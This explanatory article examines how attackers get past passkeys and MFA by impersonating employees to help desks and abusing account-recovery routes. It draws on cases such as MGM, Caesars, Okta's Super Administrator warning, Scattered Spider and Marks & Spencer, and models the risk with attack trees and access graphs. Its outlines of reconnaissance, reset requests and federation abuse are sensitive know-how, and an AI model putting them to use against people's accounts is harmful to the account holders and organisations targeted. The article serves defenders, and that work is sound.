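# Help-Desk Impersonation and Account Recovery as Ways Around Strong Authentication

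## What account recovery is and why it limits the strength of a login

Account recovery is the procedure for regaining access to an account when its owner can no longer log in. An attacker who cannot get past the normal login can try the recovery procedure instead, for example by phoning an organisation's support staff and posing as the account's owner. The 2023 breach of the casino company MGM Resorts is a well-known case.

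Suppose a payroll clerk leaves a phone on a train on Sunday night and has to work on Monday. The phone held most of the clerk's authenticators, the things a person uses to prove who they are at login, such as a password, a phone app or a security key. The clerk's employer requires multi-factor authentication (MFA), which means at least two different kinds of proof at login, and also offers passkeys. When the clerk set up a passkey, the phone generated a pair of cryptographic keys. The NI Cyber Security Centre's *Passkeys* explains that the private key stays on the device and the service keeps the public one. At each login, the phone proves that it holds the private key without revealing it. The key works only with the genuine site, so a fake login page collects nothing an attacker could use.

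Strong authentication here means MFA or a passkey that an attacker cannot easily guess, steal or relay. Much ordinary MFA does not meet this definition. In a statement that appears as the FIDO Alliance's *Passkeys are more secure than traditional ways to log in* (2026), the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) judges that an attacker can phish every traditional form of MFA, including text-message codes, app codes and push approvals. It rates passkeys as at least as secure as those methods against all common attacks on credentials, and now recommends them wherever a service supports them.

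On Monday the clerk calls the help desk, the in-house or contracted staff who can reset passwords and authenticators on request. A reset removes or replaces the passwords or authenticators that the account accepts. The help desk or the clerk then registers a new authenticator with the account, a step called binding. After that, the new phone opens the account just as the old one did. Its passkey is as hard to steal as the lost one, but nothing in its cryptography shows whether the caller was the clerk.

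Microsoft's documentation for business accounts uses the term "recovery" only for people who have lost all their registered methods. Someone who has forgotten a password but still has a working authenticator app can use self-service password reset. Similarly, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) treats using another authenticator to replace a forgotten password as ordinary binding, not recovery. "Fallback" is a broader term for any route that works when the normal login is unavailable, such as an emailed link, a printed code, or a call to the help desk.

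### Why recovery must ask for something else

Some high-security services refuse to recover accounts at all, but for most organisations the drawbacks are too great. *We've Disabled MFA for You* (Amft, Krause and colleagues, 2023) describes the dilemma. Locking people out preserves the security that MFA promised, but it frustrates them and may drive them off the service or put them off MFA altogether. Letting them back in with only a password removes the protection MFA added. The payroll clerk's employer also needs to restore the clerk's access so that people get paid.

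When someone loses the phone they use to log in, account recovery cannot require that phone. The login was strong because only that device could produce the proof, and now even the rightful owner cannot produce it. Recovery therefore has to accept other evidence, such as a saved code, a manager's word or a passport, and an attacker needs to obtain or imitate only that evidence.

NIST wants services to encourage users to set up at least two separate means of authentication, so that a user who loses one can bind a replacement using the other instead of going through account recovery. This helps little if the passkey, the code-generating app and the number for text messages were all on the same phone. NIST also requires services to treat a lost authenticator as stolen and disable it promptly, because it considers leaving a compromised authenticator active usually more harmful than cancelling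 a good one by mistake. With binding, a mistaken approval does more harm than a mistaken refusal because it gives a stranger the account, so a help desk can reasonably cancel authenticators quickly but take longer to bind new ones.

Synced passkeys are another way to avoid lockout. A credential manager, such as the one built into a phone's operating system, copies the passkey to the owner's other devices, and a replacement phone can download it. *Device-Bound vs. Synced Credentials* (2025) concludes that syncing lowers the risk of lockout, whereas passkeys that never leave one device are hard to recover if the device is lost. But the benefit depends on how many devices hold the key, and on the owner remembering the master password that usually encrypts the manager's data. Syncing also moves the recovery problem to the credential manager's provider. If an attacker can talk or click through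 that provider's recovery process, they can reach the stored keys without the employer's help desk knowing.

NIST calls the replacement of lost authenticators "the weak point in many authentication mechanisms" and attributes this to the cost of call centres, which leads organisations to choose cheap and often less secure backups. Where people handle the request, the risk is increased by social engineering, in which an attacker gets access by deceiving or pressuring a person instead of defeating a technical defence.

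Even NIST's rules leave a weaker second route into an account. NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements* bars sending login codes by email, so a password plus an emailed code is not an acceptable MFA login. But the same pair can recover an MFA-protected account, because the recovery rules accept one recovery code, which may be emailed, together with one authenticator the owner still has, which may be the password. The rules require nothing stronger for accounts at NIST's top level of assurance, where logins must resist phishing, unless the owner went through the strictest grade of identity proofing, which establishes who a person is from documents, records or biometrics. NIST requires the service to notify the owner of every recovery, so the owner can object afterward.

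In practice, recovery has often been less strict than that. Amft and colleagues set up accounts with MFA on 71 websites, then tried to get back in as though they had lost the second factor. They recovered 37 of the accounts (52%), and in most cases access to the associated email inbox was enough. On those sites, the second factor protected the account only against people who could not read the owner's email. The researchers could not recover the other 34 accounts, even though they had created them, so recovery can also lock out legitimate owners. In the team's wider survey of 1,303 sites with MFA, 179 accepted hardware tokens at login, but none offered them for recovery.

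### Security, ease and privacy

*Account Recovery (v3)* (Saxe, 2021), a reference work written for IDPro, an association of identity professionals, starts from the rule that recovery must be at least as secure as the login it replaces. If it is weaker, attackers will use it to take over accounts, and account owners may stop bothering with the login.

Saxe's family held shares through an online portal, and every year Saxe needed the tax forms and had forgotten the password. Saxe got in through the portal's recovery process by entering Saxe's wife's date of birth and her mother's maiden name. Saxe did not have to choose a new password, and the portal did not notify the account holder, so the two family facts in effect served as the login.

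Saxe then describes an "iron triangle" of security, privacy and access continuity, which means how easily the rightful owner can get back in. Improving one means giving up some of another. Saxe's bank gives up privacy. It already has to know its customers, so it can ask one who is locked out to bring government identification to a branch. This is fairly easy for the customer and hard to attack in bulk, though Saxe acknowledges that fraud is still possible. Reddit asks for no identity document. It lets users register several MFA devices and keep a backup code, but a user who loses the password, the devices and the codes loses the account permanently. Saxe considers this a balance of all three concerns. That seems to overrate how easily users can get back in, but the choice is coherent for a forum where many people would rather not be identifiable.

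Employers are usually in a position similar to the bank's. The payroll clerk has little privacy to protect from the company, which already holds a copy of the clerk's passport, and can show a badge at the IT desk in person. Remote workers can't do that, so the employer must find a substitute that works at a distance.

The triangle is a limited guide to design because it implies that every gain requires a loss elsewhere. The share portal was poor on both security and privacy, and notifying the account holder would have made it safer with almost no loss of ease. A designer should look for such improvements before trading one corner against another.

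### The arithmetic of several routes

Suppose an account has several routes in, that an attacker can try all of them, and that route *i* succeeds with probability p_i. The attacker fails only if every route fails. If the routes are independent, the chance of that is the product of the separate chances of failure, and the account falls with probability

P = 1 − (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2)…(1 − p_n).

Security analysts draw the same structure as an attack tree, a diagram that breaks an attack into simpler steps. The routes meet at an OR gate, which *Efficient and Generic Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis* (2022) defines as a point where the attack succeeds if any one branch does.

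The figures below are invented. An attacker defeats the passkey on the clerk's account 0.01% of the time, gets past the email fallback 1% of the time and deceives the help desk by impersonating the clerk 5% of the time.

| Change | Passkey | Email fallback | Help desk | Account falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01% | 1% | 5% | 5.96% |
| Perfect passkey | 0% | 1% | 5% | 5.95% |
| No email fallback | 0.01% | none | 5% | 5.01% |
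| Help desk deceived half as often | 0.01% | 1% | 2.5% | about 3.5% |
| Help desk as strong as the passkey | 0.01% | 1% | 0.01% | 1.02% |

Making the passkey perfect would lower the overall risk by a hundredth of a percentage point, while halving the help desk's error rate would lower it by nearly two and a half points. Once the help desk was as strong as the passkey, almost all the remaining risk would come from the email fallback.

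The passkey is still useful. If the account instead had a password that attackers steal 10% of the time, with the other two routes unchanged, attackers would take it over 15.4% of the time. The passkey removes most of that risk. But whether or not the routes are independent, it cannot bring the total below the 5% chance of success on the easiest remaining route.

The figures can also change. In *Passkeys*, an article for the NCSC, Whitehouse, David C and James L (2025) expect attackers to turn increasingly to recovery and reset requests by email, phone or chat as passkeys begin to frustrate them on a large scale. More attacks on the help desk may therefore offset part of what an organisation gains from a stronger login. Repeated attempts also raise the chance of a breach. If a single call has a 5% chance of succeeding, ten independent calls have about a 40% chance of at least one success.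 The formula should therefore use the chance of success over the whole campaign, which depends on whether the person taking each call can see a record of the earlier ones.

Recovery routes are most obviously not independent when they rely on the same mailbox. Li, Chen and colleagues, in *Understanding Account Recovery in the Wild and its Security Implications*, describe the registered email account as a single point of failure for a user's other accounts, because so many websites send password resets there. For alternative routes with fixed individual failure rates, this overlap makes the formula overstate the risk. If three routes each fail 1% of the time, and always because of the same stolen mailbox, the true risk is 1%, but the formula gives 2.97%.

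When recovery requires two proofs together, treating them as independent understates the risk if one theft can yield both. Suppose the help desk requires an emailed code and a saved recovery code, and an attacker has a 1% chance of getting each. Multiplying gives 0.01%. But if the account holder stored the recovery code in the same mailbox, the chance of getting both is 1%, a hundred times higher. *Efficient Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis* (2021) explains that a calculation that works up the tree branch by branch does not account for steps shared between branches, so it can produce a wrong answer. When there are only a few routes, an analyst can correct for this by calculating the risk once assuming the mailbox is stolen and once assuming it is safe, then weighting each result by the probability of that case.

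### Step-up gates

A step-up gate requires a person to give fresh or stronger proof of identity before a sensitive action. For example, a payroll system might let a clerk who logged in that morning read records, but require the passkey again before changing the bank account that receives someone's salary.

*RFC 9470*, an internet standard from the IETF, defines messages that a server can use to signal that an existing login is too weak or too old for a particular request. Extra checks before a request or action have fallbacks for the same reason that logins do, since the person being checked may be unable to give the required proof. A weak fallback therefore limits the strength of the check, just as account recovery limits the strength of a login. This also applies to the approval steps that organisations place before risky actions by AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions with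 tools.

iPhone thieves, for example, learned to watch a victim type the phone's passcode and then steal the phone. According to MacRumors' *iOS 26.4 Enables Stolen Device Protection by Default for All iPhones* (2026), the passcode was enough to empty bank accounts, read stored passwords and turn off Find My, the service that locates a missing phone. Apple responded in 2023 with Stolen Device Protection and turned it on by default in iOS 26.4. According to Apple's *About Stolen Device Protection for iPhone*, using saved passwords now requires a face or fingerprint check, with no passcode alternative. Changing the Apple Account password requires one such check, an hour's wait and then a second check, which gives the owner time to mark the phone as lost.

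Apple strengthened the check by removing the passcode as a weaker fallback, but by default the extra protection applies only away from familiar locations such as home and work. A housemate or colleague who has seen the passcode can still use it at those locations, unless the owner has set the protection to apply everywhere.

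## How attackers have used help desks to get past strong logins

The September 2023 breach of MGM Resorts is the usual example of attackers using a help desk to get past a strong login. In the popular account, they found an MGM employee on LinkedIn, phoned the help desk and breached the company in ten minutes. MGM's filings with US regulators confirm the breach and much of its cost, but not the phone call. The evidence is firmer in some less famous cases.

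### The MGM Resorts breach

MGM Resorts (2023) described the breach to the US securities regulator on 5 October in a Form 8-K, which listed companies file to report important events. More details became public in February 2024, when MGM Resorts (2024) petitioned the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, to drop a demand for information. The papers in that dispute include MGM's notice to its customers and a letter from its lawyers.

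ALPHV, a criminal group that encrypts victims' files and demands payment, posted its own account of the MGM Resorts breach on 14 September. The Record covered the statement in *MGM still responding to wide-ranging cyberattack as rumors run rampant* but could not verify it. The account of the phone call comes from vx-underground, an organisation that collects malware samples, in a post quoted in *MGM Resorts incident social engineering strikes again* (2023). Guenther, an outside analyst, also discussed the breach in SC Media.

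| Date in 2023 | Step | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Not stated | Attackers find an employee on LinkedIn and phone the help desk | Attacker's boast, relayed by vx-underground |
| 8 September | Attackers enter MGM's Okta and Azure systems and gain administrator privileges | Attacker's boast, posted by ALPHV |
| Not stated | Attackers encrypt MGM's virtual servers | Researcher's inference, in SC Media |
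| 11 September | Attackers obtain customers' personal data | Company notice |
| By 12 September | MGM detects the intrusion and shuts down systems | Company filing |
| 29 September | MGM determines that attackers took the data | Company notice |

Okta runs employees' logins for many companies, and Azure is Microsoft's cloud platform. None of the steps rests on an official finding.

The first row has the weakest evidence. SecurityWeek reported that the hackers had told vx-underground how they got in, but ALPHV's statement denied that the group had claimed responsibility to anyone, privately or publicly, before 14 September. Dissent (2023), in *AlphV responds to MGM incident and sloppy reporting*, asked whether anyone from ALPHV had contacted vx-underground, and noted that vx-underground had not retracted its post. ALPHV may have lied, or the source may have belonged to a subgroup that ALPHV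 did not regard as speaking for it, or may have had nothing to do with the attack. The many later retellings of the "10-minute conversation" add no evidence beyond the vx-underground post.

MGM's lawyers came close to denying that the attackers got in through a deceptive phone call. In a letter of 13 February 2024, they objected that the FTC appeared to assume, "incorrectly", that the incident resulted from phishing. One of the questions they cited covered phishing "by email, phone, or otherwise", which could include such a call. But if phishing means only tricking people into giving up their credentials, the denial doesn't cover a caller who asks a help desk for a reset. A week later, MGM told the FTC that the precise nature of the intrusion was still under investigation. The denial is therefore weak evidence against a help-desk call.

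In the demand it sent MGM, the FTC asked how the company verified an employee who requested a reset, who could perform one, whether the rules differed for passwords and MFA, and, if MGM used MFA, how the attackers had circumvented it. The demand made no findings on these points. In March 2025, MGM's law firm, DLA Piper (2025), announced that the FTC had withdrawn the demand and closed its investigation. MGM in turn dropped a constitutional challenge to the inquiry.

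The MGM case is weak evidence that a help-desk call can defeat a strong login, because it is unclear from MGM's public statements whether strong authentication protected the accounts the attackers used. MGM's lawyers complained that, in one question, the FTC had asked for extensive detail on security technology that MGM "did not employ". The question covered MFA, intrusion detection and several other measures, and the lawyers did not specify which ones MGM lacked. A help-desk call is still a plausible explanation for the breach because it fits methods that other organisations have documented.

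The damage is better documented. MGM estimated that the disruption cut a measure of its properties' operating earnings by about $100 million. Some of the disruption came from MGM shutting down its own systems, which it credited with keeping the attackers away from bank and card numbers. MGM also reported less than $10 million in one-time costs that quarter for consultants, lawyers and other advisers. It paid no ransom. It later settled US class actions over this breach and an earlier one in 2019 for $45 million, which insurers paid. In its annual report for 2025, filed in February 2026, MGM still described the attackers' entry only as "unauthorized access" and said state regulators were continuing to investigate.

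### Caesars and its support vendor

Caesars Entertainment, another casino company, was much more direct about how its attackers got in. Its *Form 8-K* (2023), dated 14 September, attributed suspicious activity in the company's network to a social engineering attack on an outsourced IT support vendor. The attackers copied Caesars' loyalty-programme database, which held driver's licence or social security numbers for many members.

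Caesars Entertainment told the Maine Attorney General that the intruders gained access on 18 August and began taking data on or about 23 August. Its *Notice of Data Security Incident*, sent to Maryland, says it discovered suspicious activity on 19 August, about four days before the attackers began taking data. Caesars confirmed on 7 September that they had the loyalty database.

Caesars reported no interruption to its casinos or gaming apps. It told investors it had taken steps to ensure that the attackers deleted the data, but could not guarantee that they had. SiliconANGLE (2023) cited a *Wall Street Journal* report that the attackers had demanded $30 million and received about half.

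Caesars itself told its regulator that someone had deceived its outsourced IT support. Its account is less specific than the popular MGM story, because Caesars did not disclose whether the attackers telephoned, what they asked for, or whether anyone reset an authenticator. But it shows that a company can be exposed through support staff it does not employ. Clorox's lawsuit against its help-desk contractor, Cognizant, concerns the same arrangement.

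### Why one reset can open a whole company

Okta's *Cross-Tenant Impersonation* (2023) first appeared on 1 September, a week before ALPHV claimed to have entered MGM's systems. It warned that several other Okta customers in the US had reported callers who tried to persuade IT service desk staff to reset all the MFA factors of highly privileged users. Such users can change other people's access or control important systems. Those targeted held Okta's Super Administrator role, which is among the most powerful in a company's Okta system.

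Before phoning, the callers appeared either to have the target's password already or to be able to manipulate how the company's own user directory handled the login, so only MFA still kept them out. Resetting MFA for a caller who knows the password completes the takeover, but an agent might see the reset as a limited favour because the caller still needs the password to log in.

Okta found that the attackers used a Super Administrator account to give other accounts higher privileges and reset the authenticators of existing administrators. In some cases they also removed the requirement for a second factor from the targeted company's login policies. After one wrongful reset by the help desk, the attackers could reset other accounts themselves without phoning anyone.

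They also abused inbound federation, which lets one login system accept logins made through another. Companies use it after mergers, for example, so that a parent company's staff can open a subsidiary's applications without new accounts. The attackers connected a login system they controlled to the victim's Okta system, then changed a username in their own system to match a real employee's. Okta then let them in as that employee.

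This would let the attacker open applications in the payroll clerk's name without the clerk's passkey, phone or password. The attacker would not need to ask the help desk about the clerk either, because the weak point would be someone else's account.

This raises the risk to every account in the company. Suppose, again with invented figures, that four administrators can each set up such a connection, and that an attacker has a 5% chance of persuading the help desk to reset any given one of their accounts. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 18.5%. That is about three times the 5.96% calculated earlier for the clerk's account from its own three routes, and protecting the clerk's recovery route would not reduce it.

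Okta's warning establishes that the method worked against some companies, but it names no customers and does not establish that the method was used on Caesars or MGM. The network addresses Okta published as signs of the attacks cover 29 July to 19 August 2023, a period that includes the intrusion at Caesars but ends before the one at MGM. In SC Media, the analyst Guenther drew on Okta's account to explain how administrator rights might lead to control of a company's virtual servers, and pointed to the attack on MGM as an example of what could follow, but this connection is Guenther's reconstruction.

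### The US Courts and the case against Thalha Jubair

Prosecutors have described an alleged help-desk reset in much more detail in a case involving the US federal courts. In September 2025, the US Justice Department announced charges against Thalha Jubair, a 19-year-old from London, in *United Kingdom National Charged in Connection with Multiple Cyber Attacks*. It alleged that Jubair and others carried out at least 120 network intrusions between May 2022 and September 2025, and that the victims included at least 47 US entities and paid at least $115 million in ransoms. The investigation concerned Scattered Spider, one of several names for a criminal group known for social engineering.

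The Record's *DOJ: Scattered Spider took $115 million in ransoms, breached a US court system* describes the court intrusion alleged in the complaint. Jubair allegedly called the courts' help desk on 8 January 2025 and asked for a password reset. The intruders took over two accounts and stole the names, usernames and telephone numbers of court personnel. They later entered three more accounts, including a federal judge's, and searched the judge's inbox for subpoenas about themselves and for the phrase "Scattered Spider". They also tried to enter the account of a magistrate judge who had presided over a matter involving one of them.

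The intruders used one of the compromised accounts to ask a financial services company for an emergency disclosure of customer information. After allegedly impersonating someone to the help desk, they could now use a court account to impersonate someone to another organisation. Because such a request would come from a real account, checking the sender's address would not expose it as fraudulent. A wrongful reset can therefore harm people who have no dealings with the help desk that made it.

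Besides a criminal's boasts, prosecutors cited browsing records from one of Jubair's servers, which they said showed someone using it to reset passwords for court accounts and then sign in to them. Investigators tied Jubair to the servers partly through gift cards that were bought with cryptocurrency and used for gaming and for a food delivery to his apartment complex. A court would still have to test these claims, and the Justice Department stressed that a complaint is only an allegation.

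The Justice Department did not allege that all 120 intrusions began with a help desk. According to The Record, the complaint centred on seven companies and the courts, and nearly all of those attacks began with a call to the help desk and a password reset, followed by the takeover of an administrator's account, theft of data and then encryption.

UK authorities arrested Jubair and a second person on 16 September 2025 in a separate investigation. Jubair and Owen Flowers, 18, appeared in a London court that week, accused over an attack on Transport for London. The US charges carried a maximum of 95 years in prison. The Justice Department's announcement did not name MGM or Caesars as a victim, so the charges do not justify attributing either casino breach to Jubair. Convicting someone described as a member of Scattered Spider would not justify attributing a casino breach to that person either,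 unless the charges or the judgment identified the casino. In its February 2026 annual report, MGM still referred only to "third-party criminal actors".

### Marks & Spencer

Archie Norman, chairman of the British retailer Marks & Spencer (M&S), told MPs on 8 July 2025 that attackers had first got in on 17 April through social engineering, which he called a euphemism for impersonation (House of Commons Business and Trade Sub-Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2025). He said they "appeared as an individual, with their details", rather than simply asking for a password change, and that their route in involved a third party.

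Late in the afternoon of 19 April, the Saturday of the Easter weekend, M&S realised that attackers were in its systems. Its crisis team met at ten that night, and the company told the public on 22 April. The attackers first contacted M&S directly about a week after they had entered. By then, Norman said, the systems were compromised and M&S faced weeks of rebuilding whether or not it paid a ransom. He declined to say whether it had paid one.

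Norman estimated the lost profit at about £300 million before insurance and other recoveries. Shops stayed open, but M&S normally sold about a third of its clothing and homeware online, and it lost roughly £10 million in profit each week that it could not sell them there. As at MGM, part of the disruption came from the company shutting down its own systems to contain the attack. Norman believed that Co-op, another retailer that had been attacked and was due to answer questions about it at the same hearing, had done this "probably more radically".

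Norman's testimony is stronger evidence than anything public about how attackers got into MGM, because he was a named executive describing his own company's breach to Parliament. He also said that M&S had complete details of where and how the attackers got in, and had shared them with the National Crime Agency. But he did not name the third party or say that the impostor had called a help desk or obtained a reset. His remark about changing a password suggests this, but reports that a help desk reset an M&S account go slightly beyond his testimony.

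An employer's exposure to help-desk attacks depends more on how many people can reset accounts, and whose accounts they can reset, than on the size of its workforce. Norman was therefore less persuasive about why the company was hard to defend. He said that about 50,000 people worked on its systems and that an attacker needed to be lucky with only one of them, despite password controls and two-factor authentication. That is true of attacks in which any employee's mistake can let the attacker in, but an employer with 50,000 users might have only a few dozen people who can reset accounts. They are easier to train and supervise than an entire workforce, although a mistake by any one of them could expose any account they can reset.

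### The common pattern

The joint advisory *Scattered Spider* (2023, updated July 2025) describes how these attacks usually unfold. The US Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued it with agencies from Canada, Australia and the UK, drawing on FBI investigations as recent as June 2025.

The attackers first learn who holds which role in the target organisation and collect personal details from social media, leaked databases and commercial sources. Sometimes they buy an employee's credentials. They then make several calls to find out what the help desk requires for a password reset. In later calls to employees and the help desk, they gather the information they need to impersonate a particular person. After these calls, they ask the help desk to reset that person's password or move the person's MFA to a device the attackers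 control. Once they have access, they register their own authenticators and install remote-access software.

This explains how an impostor could arrive, as at M&S, with someone's details. It also makes repeated calls riskier than the earlier calculation implied, because that calculation treated each call as an independent attempt with the same chance of success. An agent who correctly refuses a reset but explains what the caller should have ready next time makes the next call more likely to succeed. If three calls each have a 5% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 14%. If the caller learns from each refusal, and the chance rises from 5% to 10% and then 20%, the overall chance is about 32%. These figures are invented, but the direction of the change follows from what the agencies describe.

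The FBI and CISA report that the intruders also often search a victim's email and chat systems for discussion of the intrusion, and frequently join the calls where staff organise the defence. A company that has reset an account for an impostor therefore cannot assume that its internal messages about the mistake are private.

The advisory is good evidence of what the group does, but it contains no figures for how often each method succeeds. The group also uses methods that don't involve help desks. It has sent employees repeated login prompts until they pressed "Accept", and has persuaded mobile carriers to transfer victims' phone numbers to its own SIM cards.

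### Calls in the other direction

In a second kind of call, the attacker poses as the help desk and phones an employee. The FBI and CISA describe callers who claimed to be IT staff and persuaded employees to reveal their credentials, read out a one-time code or run remote-access software. Google's August 2026 analysis of the group it calls UNC6671 covers a recent case.

Reports often use "help-desk attack" both for attackers who pose as an employee to the help desk and for attackers who pose as the help desk to an employee, although the two attacks defeat different protections. In the first, the attacker asks the help desk to replace the employee's login, so the strength of that login hardly matters. The help desk makes the mistake, and the employee may know nothing about it. The second attack relies on a mistake by the employee, whose existing login is still in use.

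Passkeys help considerably against attackers who call employees while posing as IT. An employee cannot read a passkey to a stranger as they could a six-digit code, and the passkey will not work on a fake login page. But an employee who believes the caller is from IT may still install remote-access software, and the attacker can then work from a computer where the employee is already logged in.

Training can also fail if it covers calls in only one direction. Teaching employees to hang up on unexpected calls from IT and ring back on a known number does not stop a stranger from phoning the help desk in their name. A strict help-desk procedure also doesn't protect an employee whom the attacker calls directly. The attackers phone both groups in the same campaign, so a staff number or manager's name that an employee gives to a fake IT worker may later help the attacker answer the real help desk's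 questions.

Official advice has shifted toward the help desk. In July 2025, almost two years after Okta's warning, the agencies updated the advisory's list of the group's methods to include posing as employees to IT staff.

### The calls that help desks refuse

These cases show that impostors sometimes succeed and that one success can be extremely expensive. We can't tell from them how often help desks turn impostors away. Companies report breaches to regulators, and prosecutors charge people with intrusions, but a refused phone call seldom leads to either.

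The complaint in the Jubair case alleges 120 intrusions, but that total doesn't show how often help desks fail. Even if every intrusion began with a help desk, the failure rate would be 60% if the group made 200 attempts and 0.6% if it made 20,000. The 5% used in the calculations above is also only an illustration.

Attackers could still profit even if help desks refused most of their requests, because a single payment can be so large. The Record reports that two of the victims in the complaint paid $25 million and $36.2 million, together more than half of the alleged $115 million.

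Even the count of successful attacks is incomplete. Norman told MPs that M&S had reason to believe two large British companies had suffered major cyberattacks in the previous four months without reporting them, though he was relaying what others had told him. Help desks may not be able to count the impostors they refuse either, because an impostor who fails an identity check and hangs up can look like an employee who has forgotten a staff number. A help desk with no known incidents may have refused every impostor or never been called by one.

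## Listing every way into an account

An organisation can list the routes into its own accounts, even though public cases don't show how often help desks let impostors in. Defenders should do this first, because they can't strengthen or close a route they have overlooked. The list should include routes other than logins, such as a browser that is still signed in, a colleague who can approve a reset, or a payslip showing the staff number that the help desk asks for.

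### Drawing the routes as a graph

A plain list can mislead because one route often runs through another. Someone who controls the payroll clerk's phone number may be able to get into the clerk's mailbox, and from there into the work account. *User account access graphs* (2019) introduced a way to draw such connections. Each account, device or credential is a node, and an arrow from A to B means that whoever controls A can get control of B. An employer should add people as nodes, because a manager or a help-desk agent can also let someone into an account.

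*I'm Surprised So Much Is Connected* (Hammann, Crabb and colleagues, 2022) uses coloured arrows to show the ways into an account. Arrows of the same colour are all required together, such as a password and an app code, while a different colour marks an alternative, such as a recovery email. Locked and unlocked phones get separate nodes, because a locked phone may still display incoming texts. Of the 20 people the researchers interviewed in 2020, all but two used text messages as a second factor or for recovery, and almost half let their lock screens show previews, so a thief could read their codes without unlocking the phone.

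Hammann and colleagues say an account has a "backdoor" if a particular attacker can get in through recovery, perhaps by way of a connected account, but not through the normal login alone. The same account may therefore have a backdoor for someone who can divert text messages but not for someone with a list of stolen passwords.

The participants' graphs had between 30 and 59 nodes, even though the interviewers did not try to record every account. Seven people had loops in their graphs, some because two mailboxes were each other's recovery address. Anyone who takes over one mailbox in such a pair gets both, and an owner who loses both can't use either to restore the other.

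Arrows based on information are easier to miss. *SMS Goes Nuclear* (2021) draws one wherever a detail visible in one account, such as an address or identity number, matches something another account accepts as proof. One account may supply everything needed for a route or only part of it, and an attacker can combine partial matches that may look harmless separately.

### A worked example

Suppose the payroll clerk can log in with a passkey. The employer also offers a self-service reset, which sends one code to the clerk's personal mailbox and another to the clerk's phone number. The help desk will do a reset for a caller who gives the clerk's staff number, if the clerk's manager approves. The figures below are invented and measure an attacker's work in days.

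| Node | What gives control of it | Cost in days |
|---|---|---|
| Passkey | The clerk's phone and its passcode | 40 |
| Phone number | A transfer by the mobile carrier | 6 |
| Personal mailbox | Its password | 8 |
| Personal mailbox | A code sent to the phone number | 0, given the number |
| Staff number | A colleague who reveals it | 1 |
| Manager's approval | A deceived manager | 3 |
| Help-desk reset | A call, with the staff number and the approval | 1 for the call |

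The passkey route takes an attacker 40 days of work, and the help-desk route takes 1 + 3 + 1 = 5. The self-service reset takes 6 days, the time needed to get the phone number. Getting into the mailbox separately would take another 8, but an attacker with the number can use it to open the mailbox and so receive both codes.

The cost of a route is the sum of its steps, counting a shared step once. The account costs as much as its cheapest route:

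cost(account) = min(40, 6, 5) = 5 days.

If the employer makes the manager's approval much harder to fake, so that faking it takes an attacker 12 days instead of 3, the help-desk route takes 14 days in total. But the time needed to get into the account rises only from 5 days to 6, because the self-service reset is now the fastest way in. Raising it to 14 days means closing that route too. The employer can't stop the phone number from being used to open the mailbox, since the mailbox belongs to the clerk, but it can switch off the self-service reset.

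That would cost the clerk little. The self-service reset needs the clerk's phone number, so it doesn't help when the phone is missing, and when the phone is at hand the passkey usually works. In logical terms, the clerk can get in with

phone OR (staff number AND manager AND help desk).

Without the help desk, people who lost their phones would also lose access to their accounts. The graph therefore also shows which routes an employer must repair because it cannot remove them. *Formal Modeling with Account Access Graphs* (Radomirović, 2025) likewise notes that, for both organisations and individuals, some combinations of connections have led to takeovers, while the absence of others has locked owners out.

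The costs are guesses, so an analyst should check whether changing them changes which route is cheapest. In *Evaluating the Influence of Multi-Factor Authentication and Recovery Settings*, Büttner and Gruschka (2024) use a coarser scale of low, medium and high. An account gets the score of its weakest route, and a route that requires several proofs gets the score of the strongest one. This avoids false precision, but two medium proofs required together still score only medium.

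Büttner and Gruschka surveyed people about 94 Google and 91 Apple accounts in January 2023. None of the Google accounts scored high for security, and most scored low, mainly because their owners had added a recovery email address. But the researchers could not examine each recovery mailbox, so they gave all of them a low score. The result is therefore stronger evidence that Google accounts depend on other mailboxes than it is that those mailboxes were weak.

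They also found that ten of the Google accounts and 17 of the Apple accounts could become inaccessible if the owner lost a single item. In all but one of these cases, that item was the owner's main phone.

Büttner and Gruschka suggest that company administrators could use the same graphs for employees' accounts. Their Apple model left out recovery through customer service, which they considered hard to represent. An employer has to include its help desk, but it knows the desk's rules and can draw them as arrows, with another arrow for an agent who makes an exception.

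### Checking the routes by using them

An employer can read its own reset rules, but it also depends on outside services that set their own. The most detailed evidence on these services comes from Amft and colleagues, who compared the recovery process described on websites' help pages with what happened when someone tried to recover an account.

The help pages of the 1,303 websites in the survey described an average of 1.28 recovery procedures per site. The most common were contacting the site's support staff (38%) and using backup codes saved earlier (35%). About 12% referred users to a local administrator, which for a business account leaves the decision to the customer's own staff. A quarter of the sites published nothing about recovering from a lost second factor.

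The researchers tested account recovery on 71 sites, of which 28 were highly ranked, 27 were chosen at random and 16 were hand-picked, some for unusual recovery rules. They turned on the first MFA method each site offered, waited a week and tried to log in without it. If a site had no automated recovery process, they wrote to its support staff and said they had lost a backpack containing their phone and wallet. They kept access to the registered mailbox throughout.

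The testers recovered 37 of 71 accounts, 26 of them with access to the mailbox alone. Four of the 34 accounts they failed to recover were on sites that never answered. Six of the 26 had used email as the second factor from the start, so the testers had not really lost that factor. On the other 65 sites, access to the mailbox was enough to get past a different second factor in 20 cases, or 31%.

*The 2FA Illusion* (Wang, Arora and Reiter, 2023) reports that testers recovered 52.1% of the accounts using only the email address. That figure includes every method of recovery. The mailbox alone was enough for 26 of the 71 accounts, or 37%. For others, support staff accepted facts such as the account's creation date or the usual place of login, some of which a mailbox may reveal. Four sites restored access without asking for anything further.

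These rates may not hold for valuable accounts. The test accounts were free and nearly empty, and some support teams reasoned that restoring access to an unused account could do little harm. However, thirteen accounts stayed lost because the researchers declined to send identity documents or similar records, and an attacker might have gotten in by sending forged ones.

For anyone listing the routes into an account, the mismatch between recovery processes and help pages matters more than the success rate. No site's recovery process fully matched its documentation. The documentation matched the MFA and recovery methods actually available at only nine of the 71 sites. Nine sites restored access after explicitly warning that they would not, and six accounts were lost without any warning.

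The settings pages also didn't show every way into an account. On 39 sites, the testers saved backup codes and then pretended to have lost them, and 22 of those sites let them in anyway. On another 21 sites, they set up no recovery method but still recovered ten of the accounts. A defender who listed only the documented or configured routes would have missed all of these.

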